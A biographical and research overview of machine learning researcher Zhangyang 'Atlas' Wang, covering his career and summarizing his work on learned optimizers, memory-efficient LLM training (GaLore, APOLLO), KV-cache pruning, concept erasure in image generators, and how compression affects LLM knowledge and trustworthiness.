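# Zhangyang "Atlas" Wang: Career and Research

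## Education, university posts, industry roles and honors

Zhangyang "Atlas" Wang is a machine learning researcher who works on making neural networks smaller, more efficient and more reliable. He is a tenured associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), where he leads the VITA research group. Since May 2024 he has been on leave to work full-time in New York as research director of XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading company. His UT Austin faculty page, *Atlas Wang*, listed these posts in late November 2026. Several older university pages still list jobs he has left.

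Most of Wang's work is about efficiency, which matters for safety because many people run a large AI model in a different form from the one its developer trained and tested. They shrink it to fit cheaper hardware or train it further for their own purposes. Either step can change how the model handles private data, stereotypes or harmful requests while barely changing its scores on ordinary tests. In 2023 and 2024, Wang and his collaborators measured some of those changes. He now has support from a philanthropic program on the science of trustworthy AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Zhangyang “Atlas” Wang*.

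The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model (LLM) has billions of weights and learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and the share set to zero is the sparsity. Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning and quantization are the main forms of compression. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In this research, trustworthiness means measured behavior such as privacy, fairness, toxicity, ethics and robustness (how well a model handles unusual or hostile inputs), as distinct from accuracy on ordinary tasks.

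### Education

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering and information science from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in 2012 and a Ph.D. in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) in 2016. He held research internships at the US Army Research Lab in 2013, Adobe Research in 2014 and Microsoft Research in 2015, according to his author biography on Everand.

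Wang's adviser was Thomas S. Huang, one of the founders of image compression. Huang took his doctorate at MIT in 1963, taught there and at Purdue, and came to Illinois in 1980. A colleague quoted in the Illinois News Bureau's obituary, *Thomas Huang, pioneer in image compression, has died*, said his methods underlie the international standards for fax, image and video compression. Huang won the highest recognition in signal processing, pattern recognition and computer vision, and mentored more than 100 students, Wang among the later ones. He retired from teaching in 2014, halfway through Wang's doctorate, but continued his research and turned it toward deep learning. He died in April 2020, aged 83.

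Wang's dissertation, *Task-specific and interpretable feature learning* (2016), addressed a common complaint at the time that deep learning was perhaps "just a triumph of empiricism". Deep networks were beating older methods, but their designers had little theory to explain why one architecture worked and another did not. The older methods had that theoretical grounding but lacked the capacity of deep networks. Wang proposed building the structure of the older methods into the new networks.

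The old method he relied on most was sparse coding, which describes a signal, such as a patch of an image, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Given a signal x and a dictionary D, the task is to find the list of coefficients a that minimizes

½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the signal. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of this effect. (A stricter version, written with ‖a‖₀, counts the nonzero coefficients directly.) In each round, standard solvers multiply by fixed matrices, add the results, and set the small entries to zero. One layer of a neural network does almost the same computation. A designer can therefore write a few rounds of the solver as a network of a few layers, start the weights at the values the solver prescribes, and then train the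 network on the task. The solver justifies the network's structure, provides sensible initial weights, and gives meaning to the values in the middle layers.

In January 2016, Wang explained the plan in a letter to Nuit Blanche, a blog on compressive sensing, which printed it in the post *Learning A Task-Specific Deep Architecture For Clustering / D3* (2016). He wrote that three of his papers applied the same idea to different problems. One presented a network for sorting data into clusters. Another, D3, cleaned up the blocky artifacts that JPEG compression leaves in images. It used existing knowledge of how JPEG works and replaced the solver's repeated rounds with a single quick approximation. The best D3 model beat the latest competing deep network by about 1 decibel on a standard measure of image fidelity and ran 30 times faster. The speedup was by far the more striking gain, and it came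 from the model's structure rather than extra computing power. Wang's dissertation also tested two more speculative applications, judging the aesthetics of images and modeling brain responses, with results he called preliminary.

Sparsity has remained central to his work since his dissertation, which used sparse descriptions of data. His later work on compression makes the network itself sparse.

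### Texas A&M and UT Austin

Wang joined Texas A&M University in August 2017 as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering. That November, he gave a 45-minute talk on his research at the Supercomputing Conference in Denver as one of the university winners of the Lenovo AI Innovation Challenge (Texas A&M University, *Wang presents at Lenovo AI Innovation Challenge and Computing Community Consortium*, 2017).

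In 2020 he moved to UT Austin as an endowed assistant professor. In a Cockrell School of Engineering interview, *5 Questions with Cockrell’s Newest Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Expert* (2021), he talked about AutoML, which uses one machine learning system to automate the trial and error of designing another. Within AutoML, his group worked on searching for good network architectures and on "learning to optimize", which means training a model to replace a hand-written optimization algorithm. The work on learning to optimize grew fairly directly out of his dissertation.

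UT Austin promoted Wang to a tenured post, effective September 2023. He now holds the Temple Foundation Endowed Faculty Fellowship #7. He also belongs to the computer science faculty and to a graduate program in computational science at the university's Oden Institute.

### The VITA group

Wang's VITA Group began at Texas A&M and moved with him. In 2020 his page for the group gave its full name as "Visual Informatics@Texas, Austin". The group now sorts its research into three themes. The first is the efficiency, scalability and trust of LLMs. The second is optimization, including learning to optimize and "neurosymbolic" methods that combine neural networks with explicit rules. The third, and the only visual one, is generative models for images, video and 3D scenes. Wang writes on the group's site that low dimensionality connects the themes. This is the idea that large models and data sets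 often have a much simpler structure than their size suggests.

Wang's VITA Group is large for a university group. Its news log lists at least 20 new Ph.D. students between January 2021 and August 2024, and 30 papers accepted to the 2023 editions of the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). No one person leads 30 papers in a year, and much of the research with Wang's name on it is better read as the work of students, postdocs and outside partners under his direction. Even so, the group's *For Prospective Students* describes a flat structure in which every student works directly with Wang. The group asks applicants for "a true passion for mathematics" and says it has little interest in their grades.

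At least seven members of Wang's group first came as interns, undergraduates or master's students, then stayed or returned for a doctorate. Others visit from abroad for six months or more. One visitor, Lu Yin, spent a year with the group as a doctoral student from Eindhoven and is now an assistant professor at the University of Surrey.

By early 2025 the VITA Group counted 18 former Ph.D. students and postdocs, six of them in academia and twelve in industry. Those who went on to faculty jobs include:

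- Tianlong Chen (Ph.D. 2023), to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, after a postdoc at MIT and Harvard
- Wuyang Chen (Ph.D. 2023), to Simon Fraser University in Canada, after a postdoc at UC Berkeley
- Yuning You (Ph.D. 2024), to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, after a postdoc at Caltech
- Guoliang Kang (postdoc), to the University of Technology Sydney in 2021

Among those who chose industry, Yifan Jiang and Scott Hoang went to Apple, Junru Wu to Google DeepMind, Haotao Wang to Qualcomm and Xiaohan Chen to Alibaba. While they were postdocs in the group, Shiwei Liu won a Newton International Fellowship from the British Academy and the Royal Society in 2023, and Junyuan Hong won a rising-star award in machine learning and systems in 2024. Huang used to say that mentoring students was the accomplishment he was most proud of. Wang says something similar on his faculty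 page about his own students, who together have won eleven named doctoral fellowships from the National Science Foundation and companies such as Google, Apple and NVIDIA.

### Industry roles

Wang's first substantial industry post was as a visiting scholar at Amazon Search from 2021 to 2022. He worked on recommendation systems using geometric deep learning, a family of methods for data that forms a network, such as which shoppers looked at which products.

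From 2022 to 2024, alongside his job at UT Austin, he was the part-time Director of AI Research & Technology at Picsart, which makes photo and video editing tools. He led the company's work on AI video generation. His university group was also publishing on video generation, and its papers include Text2Video-Zero (2023) and StreamingT2V.

The third role took him out of the university. On February 22, 2024, XTX Markets (2024) announced that Wang would head XTY Labs, its new machine learning division. XTX had over 200 employees at the time and traded more than $250 billion a day in shares, currencies, bonds and commodities. It created the division to develop machine learning methods for financial data and put the successful ones straight into its trading. Wang described the mission as turning the latest AI breakthroughs into "tangible market advantages".

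XTY Labs was also openly a way to recruit. It offered residencies of 6 to 12 months, at junior and senior levels, to people with a strong record in academic research, including new Ph.D.s, postdocs and professors. Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX, said the idea came from the many inquiries the firm had received from exceptional candidates who were not ready to go into finance full-time. The best residents could move on to the core trading-research team in London. Part of the attraction was a research cluster of a size few university researchers ever get to use. Residents in the New York office would have access to its 100,000 processor cores, 20,000 Nvidia A100 and V100 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) and 390 petabytes of storage.

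Wang's leave from UT Austin began that May. According to a later speaker biography from Yale FDS, his job was to head XTX's new AI lab in New York. His group in Austin stayed active during the leave. Three new Ph.D. students joined in August 2024, and the group had eight papers accepted at NeurIPS the following month. Since mid-2024, Wang has therefore supervised academic research on trustworthy AI while employed full-time by a trading firm. This is relevant to readers of the later papers, though it is not improper, and many senior machine learning researchers split their time in a similar way.

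### Honors

Some of Wang's many awards recognize finished work, some recognize promise, and many are funding for research he proposed.

Wang's two main government awards are early-career research grants that are hard to get. The National Science Foundation's CAREER award, which he won in 2022, gives up to five years of funding to junior faculty who combine strong research with good teaching. He was one of nine winners that year in UT Austin's engineering school, according to the Cockrell School of Engineering's *Nine Texas Engineers Receive NSF CAREER Awards* (2022). The Army Research Office gave him its Young Investigator award in 2020 to work on the theory of sparse representation and deep learning, which his dissertation had left as an open question.

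Wang's best-known honor from a professional society is "AI's 10 to Watch", which *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE, has run since 2006 and now awards every two years. A committee picks ten rising researchers from dozens of nominees. According to IEEE Computer Society's *2022 Recipients of AI's 10 to Watch Announced*, that round was open to people up to ten years past their Ph.D.; Wang was six years past his. The magazine cited him for work on "efficient and reliable" machine learning and on sparsity, and listed robustness and trustworthiness among the areas that sparsity affects. Trustworthiness was a common theme that year, with four of the other nine citations using the word "trustworthy". The International Neural Network Society also gave Wang its Aharon Katzir Young Investigator Award for 2021, which goes to at most two people at a time, according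 to WNCG's *Atlas Wang Receives INNS 2021 Aharon Katzir Young Investigator Award* (2022).

Company awards are the largest category. In 2020 he received three, listed in Texas ECE's *Atlas Wang Receives Adobe Data Science Research Award*: one from Adobe for designing efficient recommendation models, one from IBM for AutoML, and one from Amazon for image understanding on smartphones. In 2021 J.P. Morgan gave him an award for learning to optimize and its uses in financial AI, described in Texas ECE's *Prof. Atlas Wang Receives Multiple Grants for work on Artificial Intelligence*. He therefore already had a research tie to finance when he joined XTX three years later. In 2023 he received Google's Research Scholar award, which supports early-career professors in fields that matter to Google. Texas ECE's *Jon Tamir and Atlas Wang Receive Google Research Scholar Awards* summarizes his proposal,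 which was to start a large model from the weights of smaller trained ones and then switch on only the parts that a given task needs. Sony and Meta have also funded him, and Google's TensorFlow Model Garden program has done so twice. Nearly all of this money went to work on efficiency, which is useful to companies with large computing bills.

UT Austin lists four best-paper awards for Wang and his team: from the Learning on Graphs conference in 2022, the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2024, and both the neurosymbolic conference NeuS and a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. The 2022 paper showed that useful graph neural networks, which learn from data laid out as a network, can exist inside a larger neural network whose weights have not been trained. The team also received honorable mentions from the database conference VLDB in 2024 and the systems conference MLSys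 in 2025, and won first prize in the video track of the IEEE Low-Power Computer Vision Challenge in 2021.

### The Conference on Parsimony and Learning

Wang also helped found the Conference on Parsimony and Learning (CPAL) and served as its first program chair. The conference covers research on simple structure in machine learning, including sparse models, low-rank matrices (which a program can store as the product of two much thinner matrices), and the theory of why large networks can often work at a smaller size. The VITA group announced it in May 2023 as a new venue for people who work on sparsity.

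The first call for papers, which the Calgary engineer Yani Ioannou circulated as Ioannou (2023), in *[CfP] The Conference on Parsimony and Learning (CPAL 2024)*, covered theory, algorithms, data and hardware, and invited work on robustness and interpretability "guided by parsimony principles". To make peer review more accountable, the organizers planned to name both senior reviewers who handled each accepted paper and one of the two who handled each rejected paper. They also planned to rate the ordinary reviewers.

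The first Conference on Parsimony and Learning (CPAL) took place at the University of Hong Kong on January 3–6, 2024. Wang was one of the five editors of its proceedings, and his group had four papers accepted. The second meeting was at Stanford, and the third was in Tübingen, Germany, in March 2026. By then the talks had moved beyond theory to the scaling, safety and efficiency of LLMs, according to *CPAL Conference on Parsimony and Learning 2026 in Tübingen* (2026), a report by the host, ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

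## Research on efficient models and the main collaborators

Wang's own research is also about the simple structure that CPAL covers. On the VITA Group site, he says his core mission is to "leverage, understand and expand the role of low dimensionality". Low dimensionality can save a lot of space. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, but if its rank is only 128, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same 128 basic rows, two thin matrices with about 1 million numbers in total can replace it. In his papers, Wang looks for such structure first in images, then in the weights of networks, and later in the training and memory of LLMs.

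### Learning to optimize

Wang's doctoral work turned the repeated rounds of a sparse-coding solver into the layers of a network. *Learning Deep ℓ0 Encoders* (Wang, Ling and Huang, 2015) tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a network built from two rounds of a solver for the strict version of sparse coding, which counts nonzero coefficients. With a dictionary of 128 patterns, the trained network's error was 0.92%, compared with 17.52% for two rounds of the original solver and 3.55% for ten. A baseline neural network had an error of 8.94%, which suggests that the structure taken from the solver mattered as well as the training. The network was meant to give good answers only for inputs like its training data, a restriction that has remained throughout work on this approach.

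The network was an early example of learning to optimize. A standard optimization algorithm improves a guess z by a fixed rule, such as taking a small step down the slope. A learned one uses

z(t+1) = z(t) − g(h(t), φ)

where h(t) is what the algorithm knows so far, such as earlier guesses and slopes, and g is a function with trainable parameters φ. Training runs the algorithm on many sample problems and adjusts φ until it reaches good answers quickly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Optimize*, surveyed the field and released a shared software package for comparing methods. They recommend the approach for people who solve the same type of problem over and over on similar data. On problems unlike the training set it typically fails, and it often lacks the guarantees that come with a hand-designed algorithm.

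Wang's best-developed work here concerns LISTA, a network that Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed in 2010. It imitates ISTA, a standard solver for sparse coding. With x as the signal, D the dictionary and a the coefficients, one round of ISTA is

a ← shrink(a + (1/L)·Dᵀ(x − Da))

Here L is a constant that sets the step size, and "shrink" pulls every coefficient toward zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. LISTA replaces the fixed matrices with trained ones, W₁ and W₂, so each layer computes shrink(W₁x + W₂a). LISTA often needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than ISTA, but researchers could not yet fully explain why.

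In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved that if LISTA converges to the right answer for all sufficiently sparse signals, its matrices must approach the relation W₂ = I − W₁D, so one of them is redundant. They also proved that, with this relation built in, there are weights for which the error after k layers on noiseless data is at most sB·exp(−ck), where s is the number of nonzero coefficients, B is their largest possible size and c is a positive constant. This bound shrinks by a constant factor at every layer, whereas ISTA's error generally falls only in proportion to 1/k. The proof doesn't establish that training will find good weights, but it did in the paper's 16-layer experiments.

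The next two papers removed most of the training. In *ALISTA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that a program can compute the matrix from the dictionary without training data, leaving only a step size and a threshold to learn for each layer. At the sizes of the 2018 experiments (500 coefficients, 250 measurements), the original LISTA learns about 4 million numbers, the 2018 version 2 million, and ALISTA 32. In *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduced the count to three. Their version nearly matched the best earlier models on data like the training data and beat them on signals whose sparsity or magnitudes differed from it. With only three learned numbers, the method has little room to overfit, which at least partly addresses the field's main weakness.

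### Sparse networks

From about 2020 the group put much of its effort into sparsity in the weights of neural networks. The "lottery ticket" hypothesis, popular at the time, holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach about the same accuracy if trained alone. VITA's news log lists papers on lottery tickets in the language model BERT (2020), in computer vision and graph networks (2021) and in audio (2022). Later entries cover "essential sparsity" in large pre-trained models and OWL, a pruning method for LLMs. If the hypothesis is right, much of the computation in training goes into weights that the finished model does not need, but it is hard to identify those weights in advance.

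### GaLore

Pruning saves memory in a finished model, but during training the weights take up only a fraction of the memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *GaLore* that training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model requires at least 58 gigabytes, of which the weights take 14. Adam, the standard optimizer, uses the largest share, 28 gigabytes. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient (the direction in which to change the weight) and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with erratic gradients take smaller steps.

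The usual way to save this memory is LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix and trains a low-rank addition to it. That works for fine-tuning but limits what the model can learn from scratch. GaLore keeps every weight trainable and looks for the low rank in the gradient instead. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns (m ≤ n), and a chosen rank r, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient G as usual, an m by n matrix.
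2. Every 200 steps or so, find the r most important directions in G with a singular value decomposition (SVD), and store them as an m by r matrix P.
3. Project the gradient: R = PᵀG, which has only r rows.
4. Run Adam on R, keeping both running averages at this smaller size. Call the result N.
5. Project back and update the full matrix: W ← W − ηαPN, where η is the learning rate and α a fixed scale factor.

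For a 4096 by 4096 layer, Adam's two averages normally hold 2mn, or about 33.6 million numbers. At rank 128 they hold 2nr, about 1.05 million, and P adds mr, about 0.5 million. The paper's 7-billion-parameter run used a higher rank, 1024, at which the same layer needs about 12.6 million numbers.

In step 2, GaLore chooses new directions every few hundred steps, so many low-rank changes can add up to one with full rank. With a fixed P, all changes to W would stay inside the same r directions. Zhao and colleagues' proof that gradients become low-rank covers only certain kinds of network under simplifying assumptions. They prove convergence only for a fixed P and plain gradient steps, without Adam.

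The experiments are more persuasive. After training on 19.7 billion tokens (words or word fragments), a 7-billion-parameter model using GaLore reached a perplexity of 14.65, against 14.61 with an 8-bit version of Adam. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 1 billion parameters, the scores were 15.64 for GaLore, 15.56 for ordinary training and 19.21 for LoRA. In fine-tuning, GaLore only slightly outperformed LoRA, scoring 85.89 to 85.61 on a standard set of language tasks at rank 4, and had almost no lead at rank 8.

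GaLore's projection cut the memory for optimizer states by 65.5%. Total training memory fell by 63.3% against standard 16-bit training, to 22 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. The projection accounts for only part of the total reduction: compared with 8-bit Adam, it saved 9.6 gigabytes, while a borrowed technique that updates one layer at a time and discards its gradient saved 13.5. The memory result does not show how long training would take on a consumer card. The full 7-billion-parameter training ran on 64 data-center GPUs, and in a smaller test GaLore was 17% slower than 8-bit Adam.

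*Fira* (2024) argues that GaLore hurts the model by discarding the part of the gradient that lies outside the chosen directions. *GaLore 2* (2025) lists questions the first version left open, including how well it scales to realistic training runs. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) treats GaLore as the representative low-rank optimizer.

### APOLLO

Wang also co-authored one of the sharper criticisms. *APOLLO* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single round of SVD for a 7-billion-parameter model can take about ten minutes. Repeating it every 200 steps over a run of 150,000 steps would take about five days.

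APOLLO starts from a different view of Adam. In effect, Adam multiplies each entry of the gradient by its own scaling factor. Zhu and colleagues tried a single factor for each column and found that a small model trained slightly better that way (perplexity 24.43, against 25.08 for Adam). Computing these factors exactly would still require Adam's full averages, so APOLLO estimates them from a small projected copy of the gradient:

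s_j = ‖column j of N‖ / ‖column j of R‖

R and N are the projected gradient before and after Adam, as in GaLore. APOLLO multiplies column j of the full gradient by s_j and updates the weights with the result. The projected gradient sets only the size of the step, so the update avoids GaLore's loss of directions, the problem identified in the Fira paper. P can be random because the method needs only the lengths of columns, which random projections roughly preserve. Using a random P removes the need for the SVD, and the program can regenerate P from a stored seed. APOLLO-Mini, an extreme version, uses rank 1 and one factor for the whole matrix. For the 4096 by 4096 layer, it stores about 8,200 numbers in place of Adam's 33.6 million.

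| Method (7 billion parameters, 150,000 steps) | Optimizer memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit Adam | 13 GB | 14.61 |
| 8-bit GaLore | 4.9 GB | 14.65 |
| APOLLO, rank 256 | 1.6 GB | 13.02 |
| APOLLO-Mini, rank 1 | close to 0 | 13.09 |

The freed memory allowed larger batches, and training on eight GPUs ran about three times as fast as with AdamW, the common variant of Adam. The claim that APOLLO also produces better models is less certain. Zhu and colleagues took the first two rows of this comparison from the GaLore paper without rerunning them. When they tuned AdamW's learning rate on a 350-million-parameter model, APOLLO led by 1.95 points of perplexity on short training sequences but by only 0.66 on sequences four times as long. The memory savings follow from arithmetic, so they do not depend on how well the baseline was tuned.

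### H2O

H2O applies the same idea to a trained LLM while it generates text. To avoid repeating work, an LLM stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a "KV cache", which grows with the text. For a 30-billion-parameter model handling 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the cache takes 180 gigabytes, several times the size of the model at 16 bits. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found that over 95% of the attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one, were close to zero in almost all layers of the models they examined. A few tokens, the "heavy hitters", collected most of the attention. H2O therefore fixes the size of the cache and keeps only the most recent tokens and those with the highest total attention so far, dropping the lowest-scoring older token at each step. With the cache limited to 20% of its full size, *H2O* reports little loss of accuracy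 and up to 29 times the output per second of two widely used systems. The gain over FlexGen, the system H2O was built on, was up to 3 times, which is a fairer measure of the idea itself. H2O cannot recover a dropped token, even if a later question depends on it.

### Main collaborators

These papers mark which authors contributed equally and which shared supervision. Wang's most consistent outside collaborator on optimization has been the mathematician Wotao Yin, who was then at UCLA. Yin's UCLA colleague Jialin Liu and Wang's student Xiaohan Chen are equal first authors of both the 2018 convergence proof and ALISTA. By 2021, Yin and Liu had moved to Alibaba's decision intelligence lab, where Chen later joined them.

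Zhenyu Zhang, who joined the group as a Ph.D. student in 2022, worked on three LLM papers. Zhang is first author of H2O, second author of GaLore and joint first author of APOLLO with Hanqing Zhu, who did that work as an intern at Meta. Beidi Chen of Carnegie Mellon and Yuandong Tian of Meta worked on both H2O and GaLore, and GaLore's theory builds on Tian's earlier mathematical work on neural networks. GaLore's first author, Jiawei Zhao, was at Caltech, and the paper lists Tian and Caltech's Anima Anandkumar as equal advisers, although GaLore is often associated with Wang. Wang was an equal adviser on APOLLO, with David Pan of UT Austin and Jinwon Lee of Meta.

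Among the former students and postdocs, Tianlong Chen has worked on the widest range of topics. He co-wrote H2O and the learning-to-optimize survey. He also worked with Wang and the postdoc Shiwei Liu on sparse training, which keeps many weights at zero from early in training. Another postdoc, Junyuan Hong, worked mainly on privacy and on the trustworthiness of compressed LLMs.

Wang's collaborators on vision have changed more often. Qing Ling of USTC, Wang's old university, co-authored the 2015 encoder paper and *D3* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which describes a JPEG-restoration network built under Huang. Around 2018 Wang worked with Yingyan Lin and Richard Baraniuk of Rice University on image networks that use less energy. A set of plugins for the free image editor GIMP includes three of the group's vision algorithms, for removing haze, brightening dark pictures and sharpening blurred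 ones.

### Robustness and privacy before LLMs

Wang was working on trustworthy AI well before he worked on LLMs. The VITA log for 2020 alone lists papers on privacy-preserving visual recognition, on measuring a network's uncertainty, and on several kinds of resistance to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model fail.

The paper closest to his later research is *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Researchers had already learned to shrink image-recognition networks with almost no loss of accuracy. Gui, Wang and colleagues tested whether the smaller networks were less robust to attacks. When they pruned networks in the usual way, accuracy on normal images held up, but accuracy on attacked images collapsed.

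They therefore treated the two goals as one problem. For each training image, the method finds the most damaging change an attacker could make without altering any pixel by more than a set amount. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that altered image, while capping the number of nonzero weights (pruning) and the number of distinct values those weights can take (quantization). The method also writes each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices plus a sparse correction, which combines sparsity with a structure related to low-rank factorization.

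In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method kept only 0.5% of the weights and scored 75.7% on normal images and 48.8% on attacked ones. Training a robust network first and pruning it afterward gave 73.0% and 45.7%. Most of the gain came from combining compression with robust training, since a simpler combined method that compressed only by pruning reached 75.6% and 48.1%. Storing each remaining weight in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered either score by less than a point.

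The networks were small by today's standards, and the tests covered only a few known types of attack. Almost everyone who published a compression method at the time reported its accuracy but ignored its robustness, which Gui and colleagues considered a "red flag".

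## Removing concepts and testing compressed models, 2023–2024

From 2023, Wang studied what LLMs lose besides accuracy when they are compressed, returning to the question behind the 2019 compression paper. He also worked on removing one chosen concept from a trained model while leaving the rest unchanged.

### Forget-Me-Not

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from billions of captioned pictures, many scraped from the web. They pick up real people's faces, company logos and artists' styles, often without permission. Filtering that much data is close to impossible, and retraining on a small clean set leaves a model that can draw far less. In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed removing single concepts from the finished model instead. Eric Zhang and Kai Wang, of Humphrey Shi's lab at Oregon and UIUC, were joint first authors. Shi and Zhangyang Wang, a part-time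 director at Picsart, both listed the company among their affiliations.

The method works on the part of the model that connects words to pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. At each step the prompt steers the result through "cross-attention" layers, which compute

h = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the words of the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The softmax part is a map of how strongly each region of the picture draws on each word. If the map for "Elon Musk" is near zero everywhere, the name has almost no way to shape the picture. Forget-Me-Not pushes it there by further training:

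1. Take one of a few sample images of the concept and add noise to it.
2. Run the model on the noisy image with a prompt that names the concept, and collect the attention maps for those words from every cross-attention layer.
3. Add up the squares of all the entries in those maps. This sum is the loss.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and repeat.

For some concepts, 35 rounds are enough, which takes about 30 seconds. The loss has no term that protects the model's other abilities, so the choice of which weights to train matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole image network instead of only the cross-attention layers, the model sometimes collapsed before it lost the concept.

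Simpler methods work less well than Forget-Me-Not. Deleting the tokens for "Hillary Clinton" from the vocabulary can spoil pictures of Bill Clinton, and users can still reach the concept in other ways. Training the model to draw unrelated pictures for a name removes the person but also distorts pictures of other people. Forget-Me-Not removed Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from one model at once, with only small changes of pose and style in pictures of Bill Gates. It could also restore a word's weaker meanings by removing the dominant one. Stable Diffusion drew dogs for "a photo of a mango" because people give their dogs that name, and it drew the fruit after the link to pets was removed.

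To measure forgetting, the team used textual inversion, which searches for the artificial "word" that best reproduces a given set of photographs. They ran it on the same photographs in the original and altered models and compared each result with the model's own encoding of the real name. The similarity between the two, called the "Memorization Score", is 1 for a perfect match. It fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk, from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh, and only from 0.877 to 0.808 for "horse". These scores are hard to interpret because "apple" scored 0.696 before removal, well below Musk after removal, and there is no threshold below which a concept counts as forgotten. Zhang and colleagues also reported trouble with abstract concepts and had to tune the settings by hand for some removals.

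Later tests of Forget-Me-Not were less favorable. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that on the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark (2024), the method removed styles with 88% accuracy but objects with only 46%. Removing a style also did considerable damage to other concepts, leaving accuracy at 57% for other styles and 47% for objects. When several concepts are removed in a row, *UnlearnCanvas* also reports an "unlearning rebound", in which a concept removed earlier starts to come back.

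*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) showed that removed concepts can resurface after ordinary fine-tuning, even on harmless prompts that do not mention them. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) concluded that current erasure methods often change a model's output but leave its underlying ability to generate the concept intact. Both papers take their examples from other erasure methods, but Forget-Me-Not also works by weakening the link between words and pictures, so it probably has the same weakness.

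### LLM-KICK

By 2023, researchers could prune half the weights of an LLM, or reduce each weight to 3 or 4 bits, with almost no rise in perplexity. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked whether perplexity was the right measure to use. Ajay Jaiswal of UT Austin did the work during an internship at Apple, with Wang as a co-author, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2024. Its benchmark, LLM-KICK, collects existing tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, summarizing and conversation. A compressed model passes a test if it loses no more than 5% of the original's performance.

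On the chatbot Vicuna, perplexity barely changed until pruning had removed 45–60% of the weights. Factual knowledge failed much sooner: pruned models passed a test of simple questions about people and places at 20–25% sparsity but failed it at 30–35%. Pruning in the regular patterns that chips can use to run faster reduced performance by half or more. Even 8-bit quantization, which most people assumed was harmless, reduced it by about 8–10%. The compressed models still wrote fluent sentences but got facts wrong, which perplexity does not detect.

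Performance declined more gently on multiple-choice questions, since picking the right answer is easier than producing it. At about 50% sparsity, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna had lost stored facts, but it passed when Jaiswal and colleagues put the relevant documents into the prompt because it could still find answers there.

The most practical comparison was between the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, pruned to 7 billion weights, and the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the pruned model scored 31.7% to 46.3%, depending on the pruning method, while the ordinary model scored 46.7%. LLM-KICK tested a single family of models without retraining them after compression, and it did not measure safety.

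### Decoding Compressed Trust

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) examined the safety of compressed models. Junyuan Hong led the 15 authors, who included Jaiswal, Dawn Song and Dan Hendrycks. Wang was listed second to last and Bo Li last.

They tested three 13-billion-parameter models. LLaMA-2 is a plain text predictor, while LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna were trained further for conversation. Three of the five compression methods were forms of pruning. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, Wanda also factors in how strong a signal each weight usually receives, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. All three removed two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that hardware can speed up. The other two methods were forms of quantization, tested at 8, 4 and 3 bits. GPTQ rounds weights one layer at a time and corrects for the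 error as it goes, while AWQ protects the weights that most affect the layer's output.

The trust tests came from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark that scores eight dimensions from 0 to 100:

- **Stereotype:** does the model agree with prejudiced statements?
- **Toxicity:** how abusive is its text, by an automatic rating?
- **Privacy:** does it reveal email addresses from its training data, or personal details from earlier in a conversation?
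- **Fairness:** does it predict income equally well for men and women?
- **Ethics:** does it recognize immoral actions, even when the description includes an excuse?
- **Adversarial robustness:** does it cope with wording chosen to mislead it?
- **Out-of-distribution robustness:** does it cope with unusual styles and unfamiliar events?
- **Robustness to adversarial demonstrations:** does it resist misleading examples in the prompt?

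MMLU served as the measure of ordinary ability.

At 8 bits, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter one at 16 bits. Quantizing to that size lowered scores by less than 3 points on every measure, while pruning to that size lowered them by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions. The quantized models kept the originals' weaknesses as well as their strengths. The uncompressed 7-billion-parameter models beat the 13-billion-parameter ones by over 5 points on three or four dimensions, always including fairness.

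The team then compressed LLaMA-2 Chat further. At 4 bits, no score fell more than 5 points below the original model's, and some rose. The ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ.

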